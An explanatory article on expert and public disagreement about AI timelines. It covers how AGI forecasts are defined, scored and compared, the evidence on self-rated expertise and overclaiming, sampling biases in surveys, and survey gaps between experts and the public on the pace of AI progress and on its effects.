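# Expert and Public Disagreement on AI Timelines, and Expert Overconfidence

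## What an AI timeline is and how a forecast is judged

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing most office work as well as people can. Policymakers and companies consult these forecasts when they plan, but the forecasts differ by decades. AI researchers, heads of AI companies, experienced forecasters and the general public tend to give different dates, and the experts also disagree widely among themselves.

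*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert on one large panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. AGI is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. Six months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario "AI 2027", forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, fell between these two. In February 2026 it gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

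These dates refer to different things. The 2027 milestone, which Lifland and colleagues call the Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best researchers without AI. That milestone concerns one occupation, while the panel's question covered every mainly non-physical occupation and required a commercial product with a limited running cost. A laboratory could therefore pass the 2027 milestone years before AGI in the panel's sense existed.

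Definitions explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The panel forecast a similar milestone, and its median expert gave only a 25% chance that it would arrive in 2039 or earlier, again assuming arrival this century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, also concludes that differing definitions explain part of the disagreement, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

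### A forecast as a curve over years

A complete timeline is a probability distribution that assigns some probability to each year and some to the possibility that the event never happens. Forecasters usually summarise it with a few points on the cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the event will have happened by the end of each year. Ruth and Omar, two invented forecasters, have agreed on a definition of AGI.

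| | 10% year | 50% year (median) | 90% year | Chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2029 | 2041 | 2090 | 6% |
| Omar | 2037 | 2041 | 2047 | 1% |

Ruth gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2029, 40% that it arrives between 2030 and 2041, 40% that it arrives between 2042 and 2090, 4% that it arrives later, and 6% that it never arrives. Her median is therefore 2041. Omar has the same median but concentrates his probability in far fewer years.

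Ruth and Omar have the same median but disagree for most practical purposes, and a newspaper that printed only the medians would miss this. An official deciding whether to prepare for AGI within three years would hear from Ruth that the chance is one in ten, and from Omar that it is very small. If AGI did not arrive by the end of 2050, Omar would be badly wrong, but Ruth already thinks such a delay is quite possible. Someone who puts 60% on "never" has no median year at all, even if they expect a lot from AI.

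Shortening a forecast to a single date or number leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to forecast quantities such as the share of working hours that AI will assist in 2030, and to give a range as well as a central figure. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in the answers. The other 49% was the uncertainty that individual experts expressed about their own answers, which a list of medians omits.

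In January 2026, the AI Futures Project had to correct press reports that treated 2027 as its firm prediction, when its members had never been confident of that year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. The group's much more aggressive update of November 2026 still gives a probability of between one-third and two-thirds that white-collar automation will come in 2028 or later.

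### Drawing the line: AGI and HLMI

AGI has no standard definition. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a more exact definition. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but cost ten times their wages would not qualify, nor would one that met the standard in every desk job except diplomacy. A footnote in the same report describes the threshold more loosely, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical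 work tasks. This replaces the 90th-percentile professional with top human performance, and the 90% requirement with an unspecified "vast majority".

The other common term is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They exclude tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and they tell respondents to consider whether the machines are feasible, not whether they have been adopted. "Every task" includes manual work, so if cheap software did all desk work superbly but no robot could wire a new house, the panel's AGI would have arrived but HLMI would not.

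Surveys also define HLMI differently. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task, and the forecasters who had answered the project's previous survey had a median of 2030 for it. That date can't be compared directly with one from Grace and colleagues, because the milestones and the groups of people surveyed are both different.

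### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

A forecast can be judged once its question resolves, meaning that a known outcome settles it under rules fixed in advance. One question on the 2026 panel asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. That question is settled by a figure that the evaluation group METR publishes. The panel's AGI question instead resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists, so a forecaster has to predict the panel's future opinion as well as the future of the technology.

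Murphy and colleagues point out that vague questions let both sides claim victory afterwards, because each can say it understood the question differently. Careful drafting does not always prevent this, and they had to drop one of their own questions, about the use of AI during school lessons, after many respondents misread it. Forecasts of HLMI are also hard to judge because a machine can be feasible before anyone builds it, so there may be no public evidence of when it became feasible.

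A forecaster's calibration is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and it can be checked once many questions have resolved. If a forecaster gives each of twenty events a 70% chance and about fourteen happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only ten happen, the probabilities were too high, and if eighteen happen, they were too low. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that covered about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The study found that collective forecasts generally matched the observed rates of events across 12 domains, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

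This kind of check is poorly suited to timelines because calculating a frequency requires many cases, and AGI, on any given definition, arrives once or not at all. Researchers have to judge a forecaster on other, nearer-term questions and then decide how far that record applies to timelines. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Calibration also misses something. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone with a picnic to plan. The Brier score takes in this second quality, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

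Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's own forecasters with a betting market. In the US Senate race in Iowa in November 2026, the forecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance of winning and the market gave him 43%. Turek won, so the forecasters scored (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23 and the market scored (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32. If he had lost, the scores would have been 0.27 and 0.18, and the market would have had the better score. Good Judgment's forecasters also had the better average over all 16 races the company scored, but 16 races on a single night are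 a small sample, and their results tend to be correlated.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming certainty would worsen that to 0.30. In general, someone who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and organisers can use one to pay for accuracy without giving forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

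A forecaster who gives the whole curve can also get a score much earlier. Nobody can fully grade "AGI in 2041" until AGI is built or 2041 comes. Ruth's 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 scores 0.01 if there is no AGI by then and 0.81 if there is. If Omar gives 1% for the same date, he scores 0.0001 or about 0.98. One such result is weak evidence of how well either of them forecasts, but a series would begin to show it.

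### Who makes the forecasts

Most published timelines come from AI researchers, leaders of AI companies, superforecasters and the public. AI researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill in forecasting. Company leaders see new systems first and have reason to promote them. They mostly make predictions in interviews and essays, seldom with probabilities. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Many ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. 80,000 Hours notes that skill at forecasting near-term current events may not extend to distant and radically new ones. The public's forecasts give a point of comparison for the other three groups.

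Three projects have put timeline questions to these groups in a systematic way, and much of the evidence on the dispute comes from them.

The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues, up from two venues in 2022. For each milestone, respondents gave either the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, or the probability that it would be reached by each of three set dates. The team fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and averaged the curves. This type of curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it assigns no probability to a milestone never being reached. At the start of 2026, the 2023 round was still the latest large survey of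 its kind.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term dangers to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive argument. To find the experts, the organisers contacted university departments, research laboratories and groups that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. They chose 80 experts from several hundred applicants, and 32 of the 80 specialised in AI.

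The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute launched in June 2025, asks its members new questions about once a month. Murphy and colleagues drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, and 339 of these experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had already spent many hours on earlier forecasting studies. Members are paid for each survey and can win prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. Some questions were due to resolve as early as the end of 2025, so the organisers can start scoring the panel long before its forecasts for 2040 or 2050 resolve.

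## Who counts as an expert on AI timelines

In arguments about AI timelines, "expert" can mean someone who knows how AI systems work, someone who is good at forecasting, or someone who believes they know a lot. A domain expert has work or credentials that show recognised knowledge of AI. A self-described expert's standing rests on their own rating of their knowledge, though they may also be a domain expert.

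In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) uses a stricter definition: an expert has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people, and can use them to answer new questions correctly. A reputation for expertise isn't enough, since people can be wrong about who the experts are. By this standard, nobody can yet show that they are an expert on when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows the answer. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it, even if their own conclusion is wrong. Two people who disagree about timelines can both be experts in this weaker sense.

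Four typical cases show how the three kinds of expertise come apart.

Chief executives of AI companies usually understand the technology well, but 80,000 Hours lists a lack of forecasting expertise among their weaknesses. When executives give dates without probabilities, no one can score their forecasts.

A machine-learning professor who never forecasts is a domain expert, but there is no evidence about whether they would forecast well. As 80,000 Hours points out, someone can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field.

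Superforecasters with no technical training have shown that they handle probabilities well, but they have to learn about AI from other sources, and what they learn can change their forecasts a lot. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters who had studied AI in more depth, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same definition. The extra study may explain part of that gap, but ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's members were also more likely to have joined because AI interested them.

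Well-read amateurs are the hardest group to classify. Some know the literature on timelines better than a professor does, and some have years of scored predictions on a public website, which makes them skilled forecasters whatever their job. If an amateur has no such record, outsiders have little evidence of their expertise beyond the amateur's own account.

### What self-rated expertise is worth

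*When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) examines overclaiming, which means claiming to know things that do not exist. In one experiment, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity". The researchers had invented the other three: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. In a further study, people's self-rated knowledge of a subject, such as biology, predicted overclaiming in that subject.

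People who considered themselves experts seem to have really found the fake terms familiar, rather than claiming to know them just to look good. *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) reports that researchers warned one group of 49 participants that some of the terms were fake. The warning made people readier to say they had never heard of a term, but those who considered themselves experts still overclaimed more than the rest. The researchers think confidence in a subject creates a general feeling of knowing, which makes a plausible invented word such as "meta-toxin" seem familiar because it resembles real ones.

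The last experiment tested whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes how the researchers randomly assigned people to an easy quiz about famous US cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of US geography more highly than the other groups did. They were also more likely to claim they knew places that don't exist, such as "Cashmere, Oregon". An easy quiz teaches almost nothing, so their greater confidence probably caused the overclaiming. The paper covers five studies and 570 participants.

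The quiz behind Fradera's headline about "experts" only made people feel like experts. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) separated that feeling from real knowledge. They pooled 17 of their own studies, compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that manipulated expertise. Overclaiming fell with real knowledge but rose with people's opinion of their own knowledge. Real knowledge helped most among those who considered themselves experts, although Atir and colleagues call the protection "modest". Less knowledgeable people also tended to deliberate more over each term, and may have reasoned their way into thinking they recognised it.

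A timelines survey that selects experts by asking people how much they know about AI will therefore mix people who know a lot with people who have read a few popular books and feel that they know a lot. Amateurs are especially likely to overestimate their knowledge, since introductory education produces "overly expansive self-assessments of knowledge", according to *Learning More Than You Can Know*. But the overclaiming studies covered vocabulary and place names, so they don't show how wrong a self-described expert's date for AGI is likely to be.

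A related claim is that feeling like an expert makes people less willing to listen. *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* (Ottati, Price and colleagues, 2015) calls this the earned dogmatism effect. They argue that social norms allow experts to be more dogmatic, so people who come to see themselves as experts become more dogmatic. All six of their experiments supported the idea. In one, described in Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*, 50 people recruited online took either an easy or a difficult general knowledge test.

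The evidence for earned dogmatism is weaker than the evidence for overclaiming. The six experiments had 272 participants in total, or about 45 each, according to Goldhill, a journalist at Quartz. Robert Calin-Jageman later repeated some of them and reported in 2018 that the effect appeared with some ways of making people feel expert but not with others. *Political Expertise and Open-Minded Cognition* (Ottati, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) describes the evidence on whether people's actual political knowledge makes them closed-minded as mixed. An AI researcher who dismisses an outsider's timeline may be showing earned dogmatism, or may have heard the argument many times and know what is wrong with it.

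### Do AI timelines train good intuition?

Experienced researchers often have a feel for where their field is heading. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied people who make good decisions very quickly, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next. People must also have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

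Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions and could recognise infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts and predictions of individual share prices at the other extreme, because forecasters have almost no valid cues to use. People can still develop skill under uncertainty if the environment is regular. Poker players can't know which card comes next, but they get better at spotting good bets.

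AI development does have regularities. Sarma and colleagues point to trends in computing power and to scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers train them with more computing power and data. These are reasonable cues to what AI will do next year. The two sides disagree partly about whether they are also cues to when AGI will arrive, because someone who expects current methods to reach a limit also expects the trends to stop being informative at some point. The first condition therefore holds for the near future, but it is uncertain whether it holds beyond that.

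AI timelines clearly fail the second condition. Pediatric nurses see many sick infants and soon learn whether their judgments were right. AGI can arrive only once, perhaps after the researcher who forecast it has retired, and people may still disagree about whether it has arrived.

Feedback is sometimes misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease and made his predictions come true. Sarma and colleagues discuss how AI forecasts can also shape what they predict. If an executive's short timeline attracts investment that speeds up research, AGI might arrive early even if the executive read the cues poorly.

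These are objections to relying on gut feeling, and a forecaster can avoid some of them by building an explicit model whose assumptions other people can criticise. Kahneman and Klein note that simple statistical formulas often do better than professionals where cues are weak, but that building one requires a body of similar cases and a reliable measure of the outcome. Neither exists for AGI. The forecaster has to choose a timeline model's assumptions by judgment, and that judgment is no better trained than anyone's intuition.

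People who work on AI do get plenty of feedback on shorter-term questions. Sarma and colleagues count four leading laboratories that released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. A researcher who had written down predictions of what each model would be able to do could have checked all four sets in under a month. Few fields give feedback this quickly, which is a reason to prefer people who make and check short-term predictions to people who don't.

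Kahneman and Klein's work also suggests a limit to this reply. They use "fractionated expertise" to describe the common case of a professional who is skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially, yet have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Professionals find this boundary hard to see, and good feedback on short-term tasks can make them overconfident about long-term ones. A researcher who correctly predicts the next three models has earned some trust about the fourth. How much trust they have earned about AGI depends on how far away it is, which is the point in dispute. If AGI is two years away, predicting it mostly takes short-term forecasting skill, but that skill helps very little if AGI is 25 years away.

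### How an outsider can choose between experts

Most people who need a view on timelines can't assess the technical case themselves. Goldman calls such a person a novice and asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without first becoming an expert. He considers five kinds of evidence.

A novice usually can't check the technical premises of the experts' **arguments**, but Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes. If one forecaster answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) objects that a practiced, well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who lacks that skill. This is a concern for AI timelines because some people discuss them in public every week, while many researchers never do. The test can identify someone who hasn't heard the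 standard objections, but it is much less useful for choosing between two people who have.

**Agreement** among experts seems more solid, but its value depends on how they came to agree. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone. He shows why with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let H be the claim that AGI will arrive by 2035, and suppose that two forecasters, X and Y, both expect H to be true. Then:

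new odds of H = old odds × P(X expects H | H) / P(X expects H | not H) × P(Y expects H | X does, and H) / P(Y expects H | X does, and not H)

Suppose a novice starts with even odds on H, and thinks X has a 60% chance of believing H if H is true and a 30% chance if H is false. Learning that X believes H doubles the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. If Y is equally reliable and independently reaches the same view, the odds double again to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if Y has an 80% chance of going along with X whether H is true or false, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the novice should stay at 67%. This holds even if Y doesn't always copy X, as long as Y is no more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

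People who forecast AI share many of their sources. Sarma and colleagues report that a few models, such as the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors", shape expectations about timelines across research, industry and government. Forecasting groups can also share members. 80,000 Hours mentions that Eli Lifland, one of the leaders of Samotsvety, also worked on the AI 2027 forecasts, so counting the two groups as separate votes counts him twice. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models all show it independently. The methods differ, but survey respondents and market traders can read about the models, and they have all seen the same products come out.

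Goldman says that when two experts share sources, one's agreement with the other still adds evidence if they examined the other's reasons, looked for flaws and would have rejected a bad argument. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, goes further, arguing that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that it is sometimes reasonable to go by how many experts are on each side. Levy points out that all scientists rely heavily on one another, and that it takes expertise in a field to tell healthy reliance from herding. A novice who sees fifty researchers agree about AGI should probably count them as more than one opinion and fewer than fifty, but has no good way to settle on a number.

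**Credentials** are also a form of agreement, in Goldman's view, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning certifies knowledge of the field, but no university certifies skill at predicting AGI, so a novice can't learn from a professor's title whether the professor has that skill. "Superforecaster" is an unusual credential because it depends directly on accuracy, although mostly on questions about other subjects.

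An expert's **interests** are often easier for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chief executive who is raising money has an obvious interest in short timelines, but a critic with a book to sell or a safety group with donors to persuade has interests too. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is more troublesome than an individual's, because it also undermines the agreement and credentials that a novice would otherwise rely on. Whether financial interest changes what people believe about AI is a separate empirical question.

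Goldman considers track records possibly the best evidence of expertise. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. Similarly, a novice who could not have predicted when AI would write working computer code can now see who predicted it correctly. Experts with good records can then vouch for others they have trained or assessed.

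Judging experts by their past predictions works less well for AI timelines than for eclipses. Goldman's strongest examples are questions with a huge number of possible answers, such as how to land a spacecraft on the moon, where nobody succeeds by luck. When thousands of people publish dates for AI milestones, some will be right by chance, and Kahneman and Klein warn that lucky forecasters tend to mistake their luck for skill. A single famous correct prediction is therefore weak evidence of expertise, and a novice should look for a long series of predictions that includes the misses.

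Levy doubts that Goldman's criteria can help a novice who has no idea whom to trust, because applying them well already requires trust in the right sources. This seems right for arguments and agreement among experts, but it is less convincing for scored forecasts, which a novice can check against public outcomes. The novice would still have to judge which past questions resemble the one about AGI.

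### Who ends up in the expert samples

Surveys avoid having to choose one expert by asking many, but their results depend on who is in the sample. People who expect AI to change the world have more reason to start an AI company, and 80,000 Hours describes company leaders as "obviously selected to be bullish on AI". It suspects a similar effect on Metaculus, where the volunteers who forecast AGI seem unusually interested in AI. Surveying published AI researchers in general reduces this problem, because many of them work on narrow topics and have no stake in AGI.

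Selection can shift experts' estimates in more than one direction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which covers estimates of danger rather than dates, suggests that AI researchers' grasp of the technical challenges could raise their estimates, while their choice of career and their sense that the problems are solvable could lower them. Timeline estimates could also be subject to opposing influences, since a researcher may have entered the field because progress looked fast and then spent years watching projects fail.

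Survey results also depend on who replies. Grace and colleagues heard back from 15% of the researchers they contacted for their 2023 survey, which is fairly normal. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Suppose 60% of those who replied expected AGI before 2050, but only 40% of the others did. The survey would report 60%, while the true figure for everyone contacted would be 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 40% = 43%. To limit this risk, Grace and colleagues revealed little about the survey's subject before people agreed to take it. They also looked for signs of response bias and found none that would change the results much.

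Smaller surveys are more vulnerable to self-selection. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) had 111 participants and an estimated response rate of 10%, and Field acknowledges that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part.

The most direct way to check whether non-respondents hold different views is to ask them again. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) worried that researchers who found the idea of human-level AI unlikely or confused would ignore their questionnaire. One conference speaker had told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer, and three did. Two of the three expected human-level AI earlier than both the mean and the median of their group, and the third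 gave a date between the median and the mean. These replies don't support the worry that sceptics had stayed away, but three are far too few to rule it out, and the 25 who still did not answer may be the ones who disagree most.

Researchers can also compare the people who replied with everyone they invited. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports replies from 76 of 303 invited experts, or 25%. Non-profit staff made up 34.0% of those invited and 39.5% of respondents, while AI safety specialists made up 35.6% and 38.2%. These differences are small, but the comparison covers only traits the organisers already knew, such as employer and specialism. Researchers with the same job can still differ in whether they think the question is worth answering.

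## How far experts and the public disagree

When experts and the public forecast the same measurable quantity, the public usually expects slower AI progress. But in older polls that asked when AGI or something like it would arrive, the public gave dates only a few years away. The two groups also disagree about whether AI will do more good than harm.

### Forecasts of measurable progress

The best evidence comes from LEAP, because its experts and its public sample answer identical questions. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups' answers to the first three surveys, in 2025, on 68 forecasts where it was clear whether a higher or a lower answer meant more progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%, and in 9% the difference was not statistically significant. These forecasts are weaker evidence than 68 independent ones would be, because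 they come from only 14 questions. One question could supply several forecasts, for different years and for low, middle and high estimates, and someone who expects many driverless cars in 2027 will usually expect many in 2030 too.

| Question | Experts' median | Public's median |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
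| Best AI score on FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| The same share, 2040 | 25% | 15% |

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems, many of which would take a doctoral student several days. The public's forecasts are lower than the experts' but not low. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in late 2024, so a member of the public who expected 12% by 2030 was predicting more than fortyfold growth. Superforecasters expected only 8%.

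On drugs, the public expected more than the experts did for 2027 and less for 2040. Experts may have a better idea of how long drug trials take. Murphy and colleagues also asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the fastest of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The public's average answer was slightly higher than the experts', at 26% compared with 23%.

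Careless answers probably don't explain why the public's forecasts are usually lower. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group consistently expected more progress.

The gap was wide again in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would first achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. But the three groups nearly agreed on how long a task AI would manage by the end of 2026. Experts said 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. AI could manage tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

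The public's two answers imply a sharp slowdown. The public forecast a doubling within about eight months, then a rise from 3 hours to 8 between the end of 2026 and 2037. That rise is about 1.4 doublings, or nearly eight years per doubling. The experts' medians imply roughly three years per doubling, and the superforecasters' less than two. These rates are rough, since a group's medians on two questions may come from different people. They do suggest that the public disagrees with experts mostly about whether the current pace will last, and much less about what the pace is now.

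The gap between experts and the public grew over nine months. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked both groups how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25, increasing the gap from 0.68 to 0.81. Forecasts of faster progress have recently proved more accurate. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the public and superforecasters had underestimated 18 months of progress the most, and experts somewhat less.

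### Polls in which the public expects AI sooner

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). The median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. AI researchers whom AI Impacts had surveyed two years earlier gave a 50% chance by about 2061, but for a stricter milestone that covered every task.

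*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) reports even shorter forecasts from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Between May and July 2023, the researchers asked 1,099 US adults, in a sample that matched the census, how many years away several kinds of AI were. The median answer was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

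These answers are inconsistent under the usual definitions. AGI and human-level AI mean roughly the same thing, but respondents put them three years apart. They also expected superintelligence, which would far surpass people, to arrive at the same time as human-level AI. The survey defined "robots/AIs" and "large language models" but not AGI, so respondents may have understood it in different ways. Some may have been thinking of ChatGPT, which had come out about six months earlier.

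The medians also exclude everyone who said the milestone would never happen. If 60 people out of 100 answered "never" and the other 40 gave dates around five years away, the median would be about five years, even though most of the sample never expected the milestone. In a 2024 survey of 1,026 people in Sweden, only 28.4% thought AI would ever do all jobs as well as humans, so a median date calculated from that group would be a poor measure of what Swedes in general expect.

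The AIMS figures are therefore poor evidence that the public had shorter timelines than experts. Zhang and Dafoe's result is stronger evidence because they defined the milestone and asked for probabilities. But their respondents answered more than four years before ChatGPT existed, so both polls are mainly of historical interest. In the more recent LEAP question about eight-hour tasks, from 2026, the public's median is seven years later than the experts'.

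Researchers and the public have given similar forecasts for at least one milestone, AI with subjective experience. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 838 US adults how likely such AI was to exist by certain years. The researchers' median was 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, while the public's was 30% and 60%. As with AI-discovered drugs, the public gave the higher figure for the near date and the lower one for the distant date. Technical knowledge may help less here, since there is no agreed test for machine consciousness. The public's answers also depend heavily on the survey. The median respondent to AIMS had expected sentient AI, a closely related idea, within five years.

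### Whether AI will be good

How soon people expect powerful AI doesn't determine whether they welcome it. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked AI experts and US adults about AI's effects, and McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) published the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. A news report on the survey, *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), gives the main figures. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. 51% of the public felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of experts. Both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried about too little regulation.

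Pew's newer surveys cover only the public, whose mood has hardly changed. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, compared with 50% and 10% a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026). In February, 40% of the 5,119 adults surveyed for *Americans and AI 2026* expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Familiarity doesn't seem to reduce this pessimism. Adults under 30 use AI more than older people do, but they were more likely to expect it to harm both society and themselves.

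The gap between experts and the public was much smaller in a more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 LEAP survey. In it, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive over the next 20 years, a gap of about 16 percentage points, compared with 39 in Pew's survey. The experts' figures are almost the same in both surveys, so nearly all of the difference comes from the public. LEAP's public sample consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier research, who may not feel as most Americans do even after weighting to match the US population. The answer options may also matter, because about three in ten of Pew's respondents in 2026 said the good and bad effects on society would be equal, and in a survey without that option they would have to choose one or the other.

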